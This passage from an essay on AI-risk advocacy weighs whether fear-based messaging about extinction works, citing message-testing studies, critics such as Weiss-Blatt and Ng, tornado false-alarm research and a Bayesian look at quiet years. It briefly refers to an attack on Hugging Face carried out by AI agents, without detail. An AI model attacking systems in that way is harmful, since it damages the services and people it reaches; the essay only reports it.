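Miller also asked his Twitter followers how likely a strong, organised backlash was within 20 years. Of the 1,106 who chose a probability, about 69 per cent put it above 20 per cent. Only about 1 per cent of his followers voted, and he warned against treating them as representative. The 69 per cent also includes anyone who thought a backlash unlikely but gave it, say, a one-in-four chance.

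Small signs of what Miller predicted have appeared. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that farmers in Kentucky refused to sell land to data centre developers, and that the Swiss government repeatedly declined to give contracts to Palantir, a data analysis company with a bad reputation. But the farmers may have just wanted to keep their farms, and the stigma in the Swiss case applies to one company. Investment in AI has also continued, since Anthropic was preparing for a huge flotation when Hubinger gave his warning. Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so it may still come true.

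### Talking about jobs and children instead

Trippenbach and colleagues also want the public to force a change, but they advise campaigning on harms close to daily life. They argue that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure, not as a separate problem, so campaigners should connect it with grievances people already have. The researchers sorted survey respondents in five countries into 20 groups and recommend starting with two, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", whose members tend to vote and take part in civic life. If enough of them demanded action on jobs or children, politicians would have a reason to pass broader measures that also reduce the larger risks.

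Extinction came last in their American message test and again in a British study with a stronger design. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. It registered its plan beforehand, which stops researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the data. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives the scores on the study's index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The study also measured some behaviour, and more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

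A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. The sample was reasonably large. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its request for funding, Social Change Lab planned eight groups. If it kept to that, each had about 430 people, enough to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of

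d = √(15.7 / 430) ≈ 0.19,

which is smaller than the 0.29 of the average fear appeal.

Jobs led the American test but scored only 58 in Britain. The American test included no environmental messages, so the two rankings may be compatible. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that Social Change Lab found people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare. That can also be true, because people are not necessarily most willing to act on what worries them most.

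A campaign about jobs and children may win rules only on those subjects. A ban on romantic chatbots for teenagers would not stop a company from training a model it can't control. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* concedes that these subjects are far from the rules needed for the most advanced systems, but argues that a narrow cause can widen. Its main example is Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to the "negative effects of online content". Her father's campaign began with harmful posts on Instagram and contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator powers over many kinds of harm. The government later extended the act to AI chatbots. The essay suggests that rules on testing and incident reporting could spread from everyday AI products to the most advanced models in the same way, but calls this unproven.

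Recent American laws suggest that campaigners may not need to frighten the public. In 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois later passed laws on advanced AI, and Illinois added annual independent audits. The advanced AI laws in all three states address catastrophe directly, and they passed without a mass movement. In Britain the campaign group ControlAI, with three full-time staff, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures by warning them about catastrophic risk. So a message that fails with the public can still persuade legislators, who have staff to investigate it and the power to act on it.

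Campaigners could also use both kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants gave continuous reactions to messages about AI. One story worked with both men and women, and with both conservatives and liberals. It started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure whether the ending gained more support than it lost. The ending would probably lose people like one reader of the entrepreneur's essay. That reader would join a movement against the harms AI is doing now, but not one devoted solely to extinction, because they think the arguments for that risk are wrong.

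### Whether the alarm of 2023 backfired

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues in Techdirt's *2024* (2024) that the warnings of 2023 damaged the campaigners' own cause. In the pattern she describes, campaigners terrify people and use the fear to promote strict, vaguely written rules, and those who listened come to regret it. Her examples are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 1047.

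For the AI Act, she cites Gabriele Mazzini, its lead author, who said after its adoption that it might have set the bar too high. She also cites a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on how regulation burdens young technology companies, and notes that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was not available in Europe when it was released. In California, academics, start-ups and open-source developers united against the bill because of its liability rules.

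Neither the AI Act nor SB 1047 fits Weiss-Blatt's pattern well. The AI Act was in draft before the alarm, and Mazzini's regret was about its breadth. At most, the alarm can explain the later duties for general-purpose models, which Weiss-Blatt credits to lobbying by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can have regretted its effects. The veto was a defeat, but a backfire would have left campaigners with less than if they had kept quiet, and California passed SB 53 a year later. Weiss-Blatt could not have known that in December 2024, and she was right that the incoming Trump administration would be less receptive to warnings.

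Other critics blame the warnings for making regulation too weak. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a European politician who praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed and, months later, pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch believes the companies saw the power of the extinction story and exploited it. The warnings could have made one part of a law too strict and another too weak. But both groups of critics assume the warnings had a large effect, and there is little evidence of an effect in either direction.

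Weiss-Blatt has not softened her view since. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she complains that a documentary about AI gave the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Eliezer Yudkowsky equal standing when, in her view, the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side. Her complaint would be more convincing if experts dismissed the warnings, but Hinton is among those giving them, and AI researchers' average estimate of the risk in the 2023 survey was far from negligible.

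### Testing messages and meaning them

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team and invests in AI companies, makes a narrower criticism in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that turn people against AI. He worries that lobbyists, politicians and companies will then spread those messages, leading to laws that leave everyone worse off.

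Ng was responding to a large British study that he did not name but had found through Weiss-Blatt's blog. Reletter's *AI Panic* lists a post on that blog about a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*. This is almost certainly the Social Change Lab trial, since the subject, timing and results match. Weiss-Blatt had made the same complaint in an earlier article, summarised by Ben's Bites, which accused the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory of adapting their messages to people's age, gender and politics. The phrase "dangerous AI" did better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" did better with Democrats.

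Testing messages is a normal part of campaigning for political parties, charities and companies, and public health officials have tested frightening messages for decades. Social Change Lab wrote in its funding request that it would publish all its research openly, which would let its opponents prepare for the same messages, as Ng advised his readers to do. Its whole project had a budget of $52,750, while a political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million.

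Ng is still right that a test like this selects messages for their effect, whether or not they are true. Environmental harm scored highest in Britain, but Ng thinks the public already greatly overestimates the environmental damage data centres do. If he is correct, a campaigner who follows the scores will spread a mistake because it is popular. Campaigners can guard against this by checking every message for accuracy first and testing only the ones that pass.

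A warning isn't manipulative just because it frightens people. Coxon told the public what he believed and why, and there is no sign that he chose the subject because it had scored well. Ng's criticism applies better to a campaigner who worries most about extinction but talks only about jobs. Everything that campaigner says may be true, but the audience doesn't learn the campaign's main motive or ultimate goal. Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy, but few people who see the resulting advertisements will have read it.

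Paid messengers raise the same problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign to convince the public of AI's danger includes sponsored social media posts and partnerships with influencers. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, required experienced creators to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's impact on society. Viewers can take that requirement into account only if the creators disclose it. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction could likewise mention that fear after talking about jobs, even if the message then scores a little lower.

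### What a quiet year should do to belief

Campaigners who warn of catastrophe also risk looking foolish when it doesn't come. The journalist Kevin Roose has called this a "crying wolf problem", because AI companies keep releasing new systems and no catastrophe has followed. One reader commenting on Weiss-Blatt's article in Techdirt remembered predictions in 2023 that AI would wipe out humanity in 2024, and noted that it hadn't. Another reader, who objected to the article, called it a straw man to pretend that people had expected catastrophe within 12 months.

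How much should a year without catastrophe reduce belief in a warning like Hubinger's? Take his figure as exactly 10 per cent over ten years, with the same risk r each year. The chance of surviving all ten years is then

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.9, so r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05 per cent a year. Now imagine someone who is undecided, giving a 50 per cent chance that this estimate is right and a 50 per cent chance that there is no risk at all. A quiet year was certain if there is no risk and had a probability of 98.95 per cent if the estimate is right. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, their belief in the warning should become

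(0.5 × 0.9895) / (0.5 × 0.9895 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.497.

It should fall from 50 to 49.7 per cent, which is hardly a change. The next table repeats the calculation for more alarming forecasts.

| Forecast risk over ten years | Risk each year | Belief after one quiet year | Belief after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 48.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 44.3% | 9.1% |

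One quiet year therefore doesn't refute even a forecast of 90 per cent. It is even weaker evidence if the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, because most of the risk then falls in the later years. But critics can fairly complain that if even ten safe years hardly count against a 10 per cent warning, the person who gives it can't be proved wrong in any reasonable time. To make the warning testable, that person would have to say in advance what else would lower their estimate, such as several years in which more capable models passed strict tests of whether people could control them.

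Some past alarms were more specific, and these have held up less well. Weiss-Blatt points out that the Center for AI Safety once proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The ban would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 without causing a catastrophe. Supporters can answer that a precautionary limit is not a prediction, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that every faster driver will crash. Still, people who remember the proposal have some reason to take the next one less seriously.

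Research on weather warnings gives a better idea of how people respond to false alarms, because forecasters issue so many warnings. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher, other things being equal. We would expect this pattern if people learned to ignore warnings, but the study counted casualties and did not observe how people behaved.

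Not all surveys support that explanation. In 2019 the communication researchers Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported on a survey of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Residents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, published in 2015, volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not make them follow the advice significantly more often. Telling them the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and improved their decisions. A person who has heard "30 per cent" is less likely to feel deceived when the night stays warm. By the same reasoning, "at least a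 10 per cent chance" should remain more credible than "AI will kill us all" after a decade without disaster, although nobody appears to have tested this with AI. Tornado warnings differ from extinction warnings because people can take shelter and find out within an hour whether the warning was right.

A warning that works can also look like a false alarm afterwards. The millennium bug, a fault in how older software stored dates, did little damage after programmers spent years fixing it, though experts still disagree about how much of that work was necessary. The Techdirt reader who mocked the predictions for 2024 also mocked people who credit the programmers for the lack of damage. If AI companies slow down and nothing terrible happens, people will have the same argument about Hinton and Coxon.

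### When it is right to frighten people

A driver whose brakes have failed ought to be frightened, and a friend who warns them does nothing wrong. Appealing to fear is manipulative when the fear is stronger than the facts justify or when the speaker uses it to stop people from thinking.

The first requirement is that a message be true, both in what it states and in what it implies. The broadcast about Alar relied on a real estimate of risk, but its skull and crossbones made an apple look like poison. A campaigner who describes the attack on Hugging Face should likewise separate what the agents did from what future systems might do. Sincerity is not enough, since a person can sincerely repeat a figure they have never checked.

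Whether fear is proportionate is harder to judge, because it depends on the disputed probability. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 3 per cent chance of dying within ten years from all ordinary causes. If Hubinger's estimate is right, AI is a greater danger to that person than all of those combined, and calm would be inappropriate. If the true figure is one in 100,000, a campaign that leads people to abandon their careers or decide against having children does serious harm for very little benefit. Needless fear can also deprive people of something useful. Ng blames fear of nuclear power for millions of deaths from air pollution. He exaggerates the role of fear, since utilities stopped ordering American reactors mainly because demand slowed and costs rose, but coal smoke did kill people who would have lived if more reactors had been built.

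Nobody knows the right figure, so an honest warning has to include the uncertainty. A speaker who says "more than 10 per cent" should add that this is a personal judgement and not a measurement. The caveat will mean fewer headlines, but it gives listeners a reason to look at the arguments and at what other experts think, which they need to do to make up their own minds.

Frightened people also need something they can do. Weiss-Blatt reports that some believers in an imminent apocalypse have toyed with the idea of killing AI developers. PauseAI and another group, StopAI, reject violence, and marches like PauseAI's at least give people a lawful way to act. Miller also opposed violence, and hoped for enough stigma to pause AI for decades but not enough to get anybody hurt. A reader replied that nobody could control stigma that precisely. That seems right, and it is a good reason to direct public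 anger at a company's decisions rather than portray its staff as evil.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) offers seven projects for people who can't work on the problem full time. He argues that politicians especially fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about, so ordinary people can have a large effect together by making clear that the issue matters to them. Such advice also makes a campaign more persuasive. *UK Compass*, a British study that tested five policy messages, found that the strongest named who was responsible and what should be done.

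But the lack of a remedy does not justify silence. Doctors tell patients about incurable illnesses because patients have a right to know and may want to live differently. In 2023 Hinton was entitled to say that AI might kill everyone and that he wasn't sure there was a solution, because he believed both. Repeating the warning every week to people who can do nothing about it is harder to defend, since they already know and the repetition only adds to their distress.
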